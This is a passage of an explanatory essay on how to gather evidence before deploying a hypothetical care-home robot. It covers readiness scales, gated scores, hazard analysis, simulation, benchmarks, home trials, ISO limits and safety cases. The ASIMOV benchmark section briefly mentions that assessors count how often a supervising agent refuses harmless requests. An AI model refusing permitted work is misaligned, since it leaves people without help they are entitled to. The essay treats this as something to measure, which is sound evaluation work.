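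Next, the team picks the critical technologies. A technology is critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements and it is either new or used in a new way. The project manager usually starts from a breakdown of the product into parts and asks two sets of questions about each part. The technical questions include whether the part is new, whether anyone has modified it, and whether it will work in a setting its designers didn't intend. The programme questions include whether the part directly affects something the system must do, and whether gaps in understanding it could seriously affect cost, schedule or performance. A part becomes a candidate if at least one answer in each set is "yes".

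The care-home robot's vision-language-action model would obviously qualify as a critical technology. Its wheeled base might too, even after years in warehouses, because it would now have to move among walking frames and people who change direction without warning. It is easy to overlook critical technologies that are already familiar. In 2002 GAO found that the Army had overestimated the maturity of the technologies for Crusader, a mobile artillery system. The Defense Department said the Army had failed to identify all of them as critical partly because it had long experience with some of them. The Navy also left several technologies off its list for the Columbia-class submarine in 2015, which made the programme look less risky to Congress than it was. Listing too many technologies, however, takes money and attention away from those that need the most work.

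In the third step, the team rates each critical technology. It checks the test reports, interviews the people who ran the tests, and decides whether the tested article and setting were realistic enough. If they weren't, the team can ask for more evidence or decline to assign a level. When it rates a group of technologies together, the group gets the lowest rating of any member.

The fourth step is a report that links each rating to specific evidence. Managers check the facts and write a response, and anyone who disagrees has to support the objection with evidence, which goes into the record. In the fifth step, decision-makers use the report. If a technology is immature, they can switch to a backup, draw up a plan to develop it further, or revise the project's cost and schedule. GAO considers it unacceptable to find that a technology is immature and then assume it will mature on time.

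The Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft shows why a backup is useful. None of its four critical technologies was mature when development began, but the programme had identified a mature backup for each. After an assessment in 2006 confirmed the problem, the programme changed all four. The contract still grew by $1.2 billion, and nobody can know what it would have cost with the original technologies.

Experts told GAO that a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on the technology and how fast it changes. The care-home robot's rating could therefore expire with each monthly update. Ratings can also be too high from the start. GAO cites anecdotal reports that managers have influenced ratings under budget or schedule pressure, which is a good reason to keep the robot's salespeople off the assessment team.

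### What the scale has predicted

The best-known evidence for the scale comes from GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999). GAO studied 23 technologies in military and commercial projects and compared their readiness levels with what happened later in product development. Projects did better when their technologies were mature at the start. GAO's later guide reports the results for four products:

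| Product | New technologies | Levels at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 5 | 3–5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 5 | 2–3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 1 | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 2 | 8 | None | None |

Four products can't show how much of this pattern was due to maturity. Both troubled products were weapons and both trouble-free ones were commercial, so the difference could partly reflect how the Pentagon buys weapons. The weapons also had more new technologies to combine, and GAO notes that changes in the Comanche's scope, funding and pace contributed to its problems. The outcomes compared were cost and delay, so a low level is a reasonable warning that a project will run late, but these results don't show whether technologies with high levels injure fewer people.

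GAO also found that in successful projects, which started with mature technologies, a separate science and technology organisation was responsible for maturing them, rather than the product manager. If a technology wasn't ready, managers could take more time or relax the requirements and use a proven one. In unsuccessful projects, the requirements were often rigid, and product managers had little choice but to accept immature technologies. A robot company can apply this by giving its test team the power to keep a robot in the laboratory even after the sales team has promised a delivery date.

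### Future Combat Systems

The US Army ignored this advice in Future Combat Systems, a plan for 14 weapon systems linked by an information network, which the Army hoped would make its forces lighter and more agile. In March 2008 GAO reported that 42 of the programme's 44 critical technologies were still immature. By then the programme was five years old, had spent $12 billion and was halfway through its development schedule and budget. It ended in 2011 without delivering the force the Army had planned.

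The Pentagon allowed the programme to enter full development in May 2003 despite a low rating, and the Army planned to mature the technologies while it designed the vehicles and network that depended on them. Under this strategy, a delay in any one technology caused problems for everything built around it. GAO lists the strategy among the causes of the cancellation, along with technical difficulties, cost, and too little oversight and review. It also says that managers of military projects more generally may be tempted to accept immature technology because its promised performance helps them win funding.

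Congress tightened the rules in 2006, after the 2003 decision. Under the law as GAO described it in 2020, a major weapons programme can't enter full development until the responsible official certifies, after an independent review, that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. That corresponds to level 6, while GAO recommends level 7. The official can waive the requirement if meeting it would prevent the department from achieving critical national security objectives, but must explain the decision in writing to the congressional defence committees within 30 days.

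A written explanation makes a waiver easier to challenge later, but the technology is still immature. If a programme can continue at full size after a waiver, the gate has produced little more than a record. Stopping a programme also becomes harder with time, because the people deciding have more money and reputation at stake after five years than at the start.

A care home will sometimes have good reasons to make an exception. Suppose winter illness leaves the home short of staff, and the robot's person-detection system has only reached level 6. The manager could let the robot set out trays in the dining room before residents arrive, for two weeks, with a nurse holding the stop control. The robot would then do some useful work without exposing residents to a detection system that isn't ready. The manager should sign the exception, and it should expire unless renewed.

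### Where the scale falls short

Users of the scale have complained about it for years. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology readiness levels at 40*, identified 15 challenges, grouped under system complexity, planning and review, and the validity of the assessments. Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020), in *Technology readiness levels*, gave a more systematic account based on 19 interviews with employees of seven organisations. Other critics object that the level descriptions are too open to interpretation, suit hardware better than software, and do not indicate how likely a technology is to mature further.

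The levels are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance. Level 6 isn't twice as mature as level 3, and moving from 6 to 7 may take far more work than moving from 3 to 4. Averaging the levels is therefore misleading. If three of a robot's technologies are at level 9 and its person detector is at level 3, the average of 7.5 suggests that the robot is nearly ready, even though it may not notice a resident in its path. GAO's rule of taking the lowest rating avoids this mistake.

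Rating each part separately also shows little about how the parts work together. A robot with six critical technologies has 15 pairs that could interact badly. GAO identifies interfaces and integration as a significant cause of system failures. Some engineers argue that the higher levels already cover integration, because the technology has to work inside a complete system. Others add a second scale, integration readiness levels, and combine both sets of ratings into a system readiness level. This draws attention to the connections, but arithmetic on ordinal ranks can make the result look more precise than it is. Testing the complete robot provides more convincing evidence than these ratings.

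The scale also doesn't measure harm. A readiness assessment can identify missing performance data, but GAO states that such an assessment doesn't assign a level of risk to a project. Level 9 requires successful operations, and the people running a mission decide what success means. If the care-home robot delivered meals in 40 homes for a year but knocked over three residents, each of whom broke a hip, it could still reach level 9 if its maker defined success as delivering meals on time. A gate therefore needs its own limits on injuries and near misses, whatever the readiness level.

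Readiness ratings can fall, but the scale suggests that they only rise, and this is its most serious problem for robots that learn. When the US government began developing a new group of weather satellites, the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System, only one of the 14 critical technologies was mature, and further testing showed that another was less mature than its developers had believed. A change of setting can also lower a rating, since a technology that is mature in one environment may be immature in another. GAO advises a new assessment in such cases.

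With a learned model, the technology itself can get worse, as the RECALL experiments on forgetting showed. A robot could earn level 9 in March and by April have lost some of the ability that justified the rating, even with the same hardware and product name. The rating would still accurately describe the March version, but that version would no longer be in use.

### Readiness levels for machine learning

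*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a scale from 0 to 9, starting with basic research. A team moves a model through a proof of concept, application development, integration with other software, and tests for deployment, with a review between levels. A short document called a TRL card accompanies the model and records its data, known weaknesses, tests and review decisions, so that the next team doesn't have to rediscover them.

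Lavin and colleagues treat a return to an earlier level, which they call a switchback, as a normal part of development. A team may send a model back after finding a technical gap, or a review panel may do so because the evidence is too weak. Other switchbacks are built into the process, including one from level 9, deployment, to level 4, proof of concept. This lets developers improve a deployed model while recognizing that not all of the evidence for the old version applies to the new one.

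For the care-home robot, a new model would go back to level 4 and repeat the later tests before it reached the dining room. The old version could keep working in the meantime. But if every monthly update had to repeat all these tests, the supplier might never finish testing one before the next was due. The process therefore needs change control to decide which updates require which tests. Machine-learning levels also share some of the older scale's limits. They allow for checks on safety and ethics, but a number from 0 to 9 still doesn't measure how badly a mistake would hurt someone.

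### Ando's gated score

Ando argues that readiness levels miss much of the deployment evidence that a robot's users need. The alternative is a readiness vector, a list of separate scores that nobody has to compress into one number. It has 13 dimensions in four groups:

- core capability, meaning how well the robot does its task;
- technical matters, which cover set-up, reliability, computing and energy limits, and awareness of the site's limits;
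- organisational matters, which cover human intervention, integration with existing systems, cost, and the organisation's ability to use the robot;
- assurance, which covers safety, security, governance and updates.

Ando treats the five dimensions with minimum scores (safety, security, governance, updates and awareness of the site's limits) as critical because a failure in any one can make deployment unacceptable, however well the robot works. Such a failure could, for example, cause serious harm or let an unapproved model take control. High running costs are not critical in this sense because they can make a robot a bad purchase but don't usually make it illegitimate to use.

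For people who do want a single number, Ando proposes a gated score, Ψ. Each dimension has an evidence score s between 0 and 1. Each critical dimension g has a minimum θ, and each of the other dimensions j has a weight w. In the version that blocks a robot completely when it misses a minimum, the score is:

Ψ = [∏ I(s_g ≥ θ_g)] × [∑ w_j s_j]

The symbol I equals 1 if the score reaches its minimum and 0 if it doesn't. The first bracket multiplies these values for all the critical dimensions, so a single failure makes it 0. The second bracket is a weighted average of everything else.

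Here is an invented assessment of the care-home robot, simplified to eight dimensions. Every critical dimension has a minimum of 0.80.

| Dimension | Score | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Task competence | 0.95 | Weight 0.5 |
| Reliability | 0.90 | Weight 0.3 |
| Human intervention | 0.60 | Weight 0.2 |
| Safety | 0.90 | Passes |
| Security | 0.85 | Passes |
| Governance | 0.82 | Passes |
| Site limits | 0.88 | Passes |
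| Updates | 0.60 | Fails |

The weighted average of the first three scores is:

(0.5 × 0.95) + (0.3 × 0.90) + (0.2 × 0.60) = 0.865

Because the robot fails on updates, its final score is 0 × 0.865 = 0. A plain average of all eight scores would be 0.81, which looks like a pass. That would be misleading, because the supplier has no good way to show that next month's software will be as safe as this month's, however well the robot carries trays today.

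The formula has some odd effects. If the supplier raised its update score from 0.79 to 0.80, Ψ would jump from 0 to 0.865. A robot that barely met the safety minimum would get the same Ψ as an otherwise identical robot that scored 0.99 on safety, because a critical score counts only as a pass or a fail. The decider should therefore see the whole vector. The hardest part is deciding what evidence earns a 0.80 for safety and whether 0.80 is enough for frail residents, and Ando leaves the minimums to each field.

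Ando also proposes a series of phases for collecting the evidence. The early phases cover set-up, tests in a relevant environment, and a pilot at one site, and resemble the middle of the TRL scale. Later phases cover a move to another site, a model update, and degraded conditions such as a network failure, a blocked route or a staff shortage. Auditing continues throughout. Because the later phases can show that a robot is no longer ready, the series suits the care-home robot better than a scale that stops at successful operation. A supplier that hasn't tested something should say so on a short evidence card, so that buyers don't assume the robot passed.

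### The T0–T5 levels

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, also proposes a scale of levels, but its six levels measure how strongly the evidence supports trusting a robot in a particular use. A level applies to one combination of robot, software, task, site and supervision, so the care-home robot could hold a higher level for carrying linen in the service corridor than for carrying trays in the dining room.

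| Level | What the evidence supports | What a robot must show to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| T0: none | No claim about deployment, even if demonstrations look good | Nothing |
| T1: constrained | Narrow, mostly preset behaviour under constant supervision | Repeatable behaviour within independent limits on speed, force and workspace |
| T2: partial | Selected skills, with a person ready to help in time | Live monitoring, clear limits on authority, and set responses to known faults |
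| T3: conditional | A complete task under specified conditions | Tests of the whole task, including recovery, and of whether the robot detects trouble early enough to stop or ask for help |
| T4: high | Several tasks, without relying on immediate human help | Proof that it can handle defined, foreseeable failures, with local protection that survives the loss of its model or network |
| T5: sustained | Continued use as software, tasks and conditions change | Traceable updates, tests for lost abilities, lessons from incidents, and repeated reviews |

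Each level includes the requirements of those below it. A better model or a higher benchmark score isn't enough for promotion, because the safeguards, evidence and management must also improve. A robot can lose a level if its evidence expires, its monitoring stops working, an incident remains unresolved, or its configuration or site changes.

Assessors consider five dimensions: capability, safety, system assurance (whether the sensors, controls and protective hardware are dependable), evidence, and the management of the robot in use. The overall level can't be higher than the lowest level among the dimensions that matter for safety. Suppose the care-home robot has T4 capability and T3 safeguards, but its evidence supports only T2 because nobody has tested a complete meal delivery around residents. The robot is at T2 for that task, however well it performs in a demonstration. A much simpler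 machine could reach T4 if it did a few jobs within narrow, thoroughly tested limits.

The move from T3 to T4 would matter most on a night shift. At T3, the robot may still depend on a person responding in time, which might be reasonable at lunch with four staff in the room. At three in the morning, with one nurse helping a resident at the far end of the building, the robot would have to handle foreseeable failures by itself. The home could use the robot by day and keep it parked at night until there was evidence that it had reached T4.

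Placing T5, sustained trust under change, at the top of the ladder is less convincing for the care-home robot, which would receive new software from its first month. It would need some of T5's update controls while still at T1. The levels partly allow for this, since change management counts at every level and a changed configuration can trigger a downgrade. A care home should ask about updates at the first gate, even if the supplier considers T5 years away.

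The T-levels also lack numerical thresholds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* presents them as a way to compare claims and sets no certification standard, so each field would have to define its own thresholds, required tests and acceptable risk. Two assessors could therefore give the same robot different levels, much as engineers disagree about what makes a test environment "relevant".

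### Testing the proposals themselves

Nobody has yet shown that either proposal predicts incidents in the field, and the T-levels are only a few months old.

The test that Ando proposes, comparing scores at the start of a pilot with later interventions, has to allow for exposure. A simple model for a single readiness score s would be:

expected interventions = hours × e^(a − b × s)

Here e is the constant, about 2.718, a sets the base rate, and b measures how strongly the score predicts the outcome. If b were close to zero, the score would be useless for predicting the outcome. Even a strong result would only show that the score predicts interventions, which are much more common than injuries and may have different causes.

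If homes accept only robots that meet every minimum at a gate, nobody finds out how the rejected ones would have performed, so nobody can tell whether the minimums are too strict or too loose. Researchers could test robots with a range of scores in places where a mistake can't hurt a resident, such as an empty laundry, but they would still have to show that the results carry over to a dining room.

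## Evidence to gather before the robot works near people

A manufacturer can learn a lot about a robot before any resident comes within its reach. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* orders this work by increasing realism and danger. Engineers start with written analysis, then test the model on recorded data, in simulation, and with the real computers or motors connected to a simulated world. They then test the whole robot in a controlled space and finally run a small pilot. Engineers can also return to earlier stages. If the robot drops a tray in the test hall, they should add that situation to the simulation and test every later version on it.

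### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis means working out how the robot could hurt someone before deciding what to test. One widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Analysts take each command the machine can give and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong moment, or to keep it up for the wrong length of time. Here is how this might look when the hypothetical care-home robot puts down a cup of tea:

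| Question about "open the gripper" | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| Given when it shouldn't be? | The cup is over a resident's lap |
| Not given when it should be? | A resident pulls at the cup, the robot holds on, and the tea spills |
| Too early or too late? | The cup is still 5 cm above the table |
| Stopped too soon? | The gripper half opens and drags the cup over as the arm withdraws |

Each answer leads to a requirement and then to a test. To prevent the early release, engineers could require the gripper to stay closed until its force sensors show that the table is carrying the cup's weight. They would then test the gripper with soft tablecloths and wobbly tables.

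The analysis can't show how often any of this will happen, and it covers only what the analysts think of. The second limit is serious because robots can receive open-ended instructions. Rachman and colleagues imagine a resident asking a humanoid to run a bath, "nice and toasty". The request sounds harmless, but the danger depends on the water temperature and the resident's skin. Similarly, extending an arm by 30 cm is safe in an empty corridor but could knock over someone standing beside the robot, so analysts can't judge whether a command is safe without considering the surroundings.

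### Simulation

Engineers can simulate a resident falling in front of the robot ten thousand times without injuring anyone. They can vary the lighting, the floor, the weight of the tray and the delay in the camera signal, and combine faults that would be dangerous to arrange in a real room. But the number of runs is a poor measure of how thorough the testing is, because ten thousand versions of one collision, with the chair in slightly different places, may all have the same cause. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends grouping cases by cause and measuring coverage by the kinds of risk tested.

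Simulated results are useful only if they predict real ones. Researchers check this by running the same robot policies in simulation and in the real world and comparing the scores. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang et al., 2025) made this comparison using simulations built from video of real scenes. The tasks were packing plush toys, routing a rope and pushing a block, and the simulated results correlated strongly with the real ones. This is encouraging for a robot that handles linen, because soft objects are hard to simulate.

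Simulated scores can correlate strongly with real ones and still be far too high. Suppose four versions of the care-home robot's software score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% in simulation and 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% in a real room. The correlation is perfect, and the simulated scores rank the versions correctly. But a home that set its threshold at 85% in simulation would accept a robot that fails half the time. Simulation is good for choosing between versions and finding failures to investigate, but anyone who wants to use a simulated score as a threshold first needs to check the size of the error as well as the ranking.

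They also need to check the simulator's error on the specific quantity they want to predict. A simulator that accurately predicts how often the robot folds a towel might be badly wrong about how hard the robot's elbow hits a person. Contact forces depend on details such as padding, joint stiffness and control delays, and a scene can look realistic while getting all of them wrong. Simulated people are probably the weakest part. Programmers can make a figure walk into the robot's path, but they have much less information about how a resident with dementia would act after mistaking the robot for an intruder.

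### Benchmarks of physical common sense

A robot can move exactly as intended and still do something foolish, such as putting a hot dish on a bed. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks are the best-known tests of this kind of judgement. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version. It drew on real scenes and hospital injury reports, and contained about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.

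The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, followed in September 2025. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on one of DeepMind's robot models, the new version covered rare injuries better and added AI-generated video and questions about physical limits. In one part, models estimate how likely and how severe an injury would be. Another tests whether they follow a particular robot body's limits, such as how much it can lift, and a third shows them a developing danger on video.

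*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced ASIMOV-2.0, found several gaps in leading models. According to Eide and Holt's summary, the models understood danger better in text than in video, none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific body, and small models that run on the robot itself scored lower than large ones in the cloud. If a care home has patchy wireless coverage and its robot switches to a smaller onboard model whenever it loses its connection, the home needs that model's score too.

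The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It tests an AI agent that supervises a robot and passes tasks to the vision-language-action model. Google DeepMind lists four things the agent should do: refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, avoid giving the vision-language-action model tasks it is unlikely to manage, and ask a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear. In the care home, that would mean declining to lift a resident, stopping when a hand reaches into the tray, leaving an unfamiliar type of bed rail alone, and asking which of two Mrs Smiths ordered the soup.

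These abilities are more relevant to a deployment gate than answers to written questions. But a supervising agent can decide to stop at the right moment and the robot may still be too heavy or too slow to stop in time. Eide and Holt call the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it doesn't certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. An assessor should also count how often the agent refuses harmless requests.

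### Trials on the real robot

The largest recent test of a humanoid in unfamiliar homes came from Figure, a Californian robot company. Its chief executive announced in September 2026 that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there without new training (Adcock, 2026). The robots ran Helix 2.5, a model Figure had first trained on a large collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities.

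Figure set stricter rules than most robot demonstrations follow. According to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language account of the company's results, a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. In the living room, it had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy. For the laundry, it had to fold four towels and put them in a basket. For the bed, it had to place two pillows and both upper corners of the cover at the head and spread the cover out. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended as a failure.

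The company compared Helix 2.5 with a model of the same design that had the same task training but had never seen the recordings of people:

| Task | Without the human recordings | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All trials | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

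Figure reports the lower total as 9%, though its counts come to 8.3%. Either way, the comparison is strong evidence that the recordings helped, because Figure kept everything else the same. The robots had already learned these three chores elsewhere, with a separately trained version of the model for each chore, but the homes and objects were new. Figure used an AI model and then human reviewers to check that the test toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the training data for the tasks.

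Whole-task scoring can make a fairly capable robot look worse than it is at individual movements. If each of 14 toys were an independent attempt with the same chance of success p, a 40% success rate for the room would imply:

p = 0.40^(1/14) ≈ 0.94

A robot that handles 94% of toys correctly still leaves most rooms unfinished. Figure measured finished rooms, which is more useful because that is what the customer cares about. The results are also far more informative than the company's earlier video of a robot loading and unloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that Figure had given no error rate for that task and hadn't said how many attempts the footage took. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, still sees a substantial gap between the new results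 and dependable housework. That seems right, since the robot fails 44% of the time.

More importantly for a gate, the 56% success rate doesn't measure harm. The success criteria concern where the toys, towels and bedding end up. A robot that knocked over a lamp on its way to the basket could still succeed, provided nobody had to step in. A towel that missed the basket and a run that someone stopped to prevent an injury both count as failures. A robot could improve from 56% to 90% by moving faster and taking more risks. None of the three tasks required it to hand anything to a person or work around someone in the bed.

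A manufacturer preparing the robot to work in the care home's dining room would need a second set of measurements from its closed-space trials. These should include the smallest distance between the robot and a person, every contact and its force, how long a person took to intervene, and the number of unsafe successes. The trials should include long shifts, because motors heat up and sensors drift. Engineers should also cause faults on purpose, for example by delaying the camera feed or cutting the network while the robot is holding a full tray. The trials should also include adversarial testing, in which a team tries to make the robot behave unsafely, with physical safeguards in place.

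Closed-space trials with trained actors are limited because the actors know the robot is coming and can jump out of the way. Also, a few hundred trials without a failure cannot rule out a true failure rate that is too high for frail residents.

### Stopping, falling and touching

Some questions about harm have answers in metres and newtons, and engineers can measure them without knowing what the learned model will do. The simplest is how far the robot travels after it detects someone. If v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its braking rate, the stopping distance is:

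d = v × t + v² / 2a

Suppose the care-home robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes gently, at 1 m/s², to avoid spilling the soup. When travelling at 1 m/s, it needs 0.8 m to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed that machinery standards usually assume, would cover another 2.1 m in the 1.3 seconds before it stopped. The robot would therefore have to start reacting when the person was 2.9 m away. If the robot were travelling at 0.3 m/s, that distance would fall to 1.1 m, which is still more space than most dining rooms leave between tables.

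Stopping tests should use the heaviest load, a wet floor, worn brakes and a low battery. Engineers should repeat them with the computer that runs the model frozen, since the robot most needs to stop when its normal control software has failed.

Falling needs separate tests, and even a machine on four wheels can tip over. Suppose the robot weighs 90 kg, its centre of mass is 25 cm in from the edge of its base, and a resident who is losing her balance grabs it 1.1 m above the floor. A sideways pull of about 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20 kg suitcase, would be enough to tip it:

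(90 × 9.8 × 0.25) / 1.1 ≈ 200 N

A falling adult could easily pull that hard. The maker might need to lower the batteries or widen the base, and should then test the change by pulling on a real robot with its arms extended.

A humanoid robot can release more energy by falling over than by walking into someone. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) gives the weight of Figure's current robot as 61 kg and its top walking speed as 1.2 m/s. At that speed, it has about 44 joules of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, falling over would release about 540 joules, twelve times as much. Its soft covering may help in a light collision, but a test of walking collisions wouldn't show what happens when the robot lands on someone.

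The third kind of evidence comes from contact tests. Engineers drive the robot into an instrument with springs and sensors that stands in for part of the body, and record the force and pressure. They distinguish between a brief blow, where the person can recoil, and clamping, where the robot traps the person against a wall or table. For most parts of the body, the limits on force and pressure are lower for clamping.

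### Standards that set a pass mark

Measured forces have to be compared with limits, and the main source of those limits is ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as sold, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the load and the surroundings. The 2025 edition incorporated ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document on robots that share space with workers. An industrial robot can work beside a person if it always keeps enough distance to stop in time, or if its speed and force are limited enough that contact won't injure anyone. The stopping distances above suggest that the care-home robot would have to rely on the second approach.

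ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as two masses joined by a spring. The highest permitted speed is:

v = F / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m_h + 1/m_r)

F is the force limit for that part of the body, k is the body part's stiffness, and m_h and m_r are the effective masses of the person and the robot. For a brief blow to the chest, the document gives a limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg. If the whole 90 kg care-home robot rolls into someone, μ is 27.7 kg and the highest permitted speed is 0.34 m/s, about a quarter of normal walking pace.

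Even this speed may be too fast for a care home. The document was written with factory workers in mind, and its pressure limits come from a study of when healthy adults begin to feel pain. A ninety-year-old with brittle bones may not be able to take the same blow. If the home's medical adviser halved the force limit as a precaution, the permitted speed would fall to 0.17 m/s, and lunch would arrive cold. Padding would soften the contact and so allow a higher speed, and the maker could demonstrate this with new measurements.

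Standards also limit how often a protective function may fail. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, grades these functions by performance level. Level d, which is common for robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* expresses the hope that AI systems will meet standards like this one once the gaps in models' understanding are closed, but AI systems are still far from that. If a model judged 99.9% of dangerous situations correctly and faced one every hour, it would fail about once in 1,000 hours, a thousand times too often for level d. For now, makers have good reason to assign speed limits and emergency stops to simple, separate controllers and treat the model's judgement as an additional layer of protection.

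ISO 13482 fits the care-home robot better than ISO 10218 does. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant robots" that fetch and carry, and ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more widely. Makers who follow it have to deal with hazards that factory standards barely cover, such as wrong decisions by the robot. It excludes medical devices, so a robot that also hands out prescribed tablets could fall outside it. It is also less useful as a pass-or-fail test because it leaves many limits to the maker's risk assessment, so two makers could both follow it and set different limits on contact force.

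There is no finished standard specifically for robots that must balance to stay upright. ISO is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that depend on active control for their stability, whether they have legs or wheels. It must define a safe stop for such a machine, the problem that Siemens' engineers ran into with their humanoid. A September 2026 review of five ISO texts relevant to humanoids found that none had been published. A supplier that advertises a humanoid as "ISO certified" is therefore probably referring to a component, to its quality system, or to a standard written for other robots. Even once ISO 25785-1 is finished, it won't cover robots in care homes, because it is written for industrial sites.

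Standards are usually voluntary unless a law gives them force, as the EU Machinery Regulation can. They also lag behind new robots because committees write limits for hazards that people already understand, so a robot can pass every applicable test and still do something that no test covers.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

By this stage, the maker of the care-home robot would have a hazard list, simulation results, benchmark scores, trial records and force measurements. Someone still has to write a safety case explaining why this evidence shows the robot is safe enough for the dining room. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. California has begun to require one from driverless-car companies.

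The argument starts with a narrow claim. For this robot, it might be: "With software version 14, the robot can carry trays in this dining room from noon to two, at up to 0.3 m/s and with a nurse present, at an acceptable risk to residents." The maker then divides the claim into smaller ones. Three of them could look like this, with invented evidence:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would overturn it |
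|---|---|---|---|
| A collision won't seriously injure a resident | A separate controller caps speed, whatever the model asks for | Force measurements with a full tray; 500 attempts to exceed the cap | Medical advice that the force limit is too high for these residents |
| A spill won't scald anyone | The kitchen serves drinks below a set temperature, in cups with lids | Temperature records; 200 tipped cups | A lid that comes off, or staff who leave lids off when busy |
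| Residents won't fall while leaning on the robot | It refuses requests for support, and its base resists tipping | 300 staged requests; pull tests | A resident who grabs it without asking |

Unlike a stack of test reports, the argument column shows why the force measurements matter, and that they matter only as long as the separate controller works. It also shows a weakness in the last row, where the claim depends almost entirely on the pull tests because refusing requests doesn't help when a resident grabs the robot silently.

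*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* distinguishes four kinds of evidence that a safety case can combine. A mathematical proof holds only if its model of the robot is right. A statistical estimate depends on how well the sample represents real use, and a controlled test covers only the situations tested. Records from actual use are the most realistic, but an absence of injuries may mean only that the robot has done little work or that staff have been careful. The survey warns against combining these kinds of evidence as if they were independent. For example, if the simulation and the force tests both assume that the robot carries a 2 kg tray, both become less reliable as evidence when it carries a 5 kg teapot.

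UL 4600 is the usual model for this kind of document. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards body, first published it in 2020, mainly for driverless vehicles, though it also covers other autonomous products. The developer has to make a safety case, work through long lists of hazards and common mistakes, explain any omissions, and submit the result to an independent assessment. The standard sets no maximum force or minimum number of test miles. The developer must also choose measurements that will show, once the product is in use, whether the assumptions in the case still hold. For the second claim above, the home could check how often cups leave the kitchen without lids.

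This flexibility suits a new kind of robot for which nobody has agreed limits, but it also lets the developer choose both the argument and the evidence. Leveson criticised safety cases on these grounds in 2011, arguing that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She thought engineers should try to find out how the system could be unsafe.

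The RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft is the standard example of a failed safety case. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case was supposed to have identified such dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had left about 40% of its hazards unresolved. Many of the people involved had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft flown for more than 30 years was safe anyway.

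Defenders of safety cases reply that a reviewer can demand evidence against the developer's claims. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* requires developers to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to answer each one or admit that it remains open. The last column of the table above is a simple version of this record. An assessor of the care-home robot could also ask for the ten worst trials, the results of every test the maker ran but left out of the safety case, and a report from a separate team paid to find failures.

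This answers Leveson's criticism well, as long as the reviewer knows enough to ask those questions and has the power to reject the safety case. The Nimrod safety case was accepted even though it had an independent adviser. A care-home manager who has to review a 300-page document before a delivery date is in a weaker position, and would do better to hire an assessor whose fee doesn't depend on the robot being approved.

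## Clinical trial phases as a way to expose people in steps

No matter how good the safety case for a care-home robot is, some resident has to be the first to eat lunch beside it. Drug developers face the same problem with new drugs, because animal studies reduce the risk to the first human volunteer but can't remove it. They give the drug to a few people, study what happens, and only then give it to more.

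### The four phases

The usual sequence appears in FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research:

| Phase | People | Length | Main question | Failures it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | How much of the drug can the body tolerate? | Fast or common reactions |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Is it safe enough in patients to justify a large trial, and how should that trial work? | Side effects that healthy volunteers didn't have |
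| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | Does it help? | Useless drugs, and less common or slower side effects |
| 4 | Several thousand patients, after approval | Varies | What happens in ordinary use? | Rare or delayed harms |

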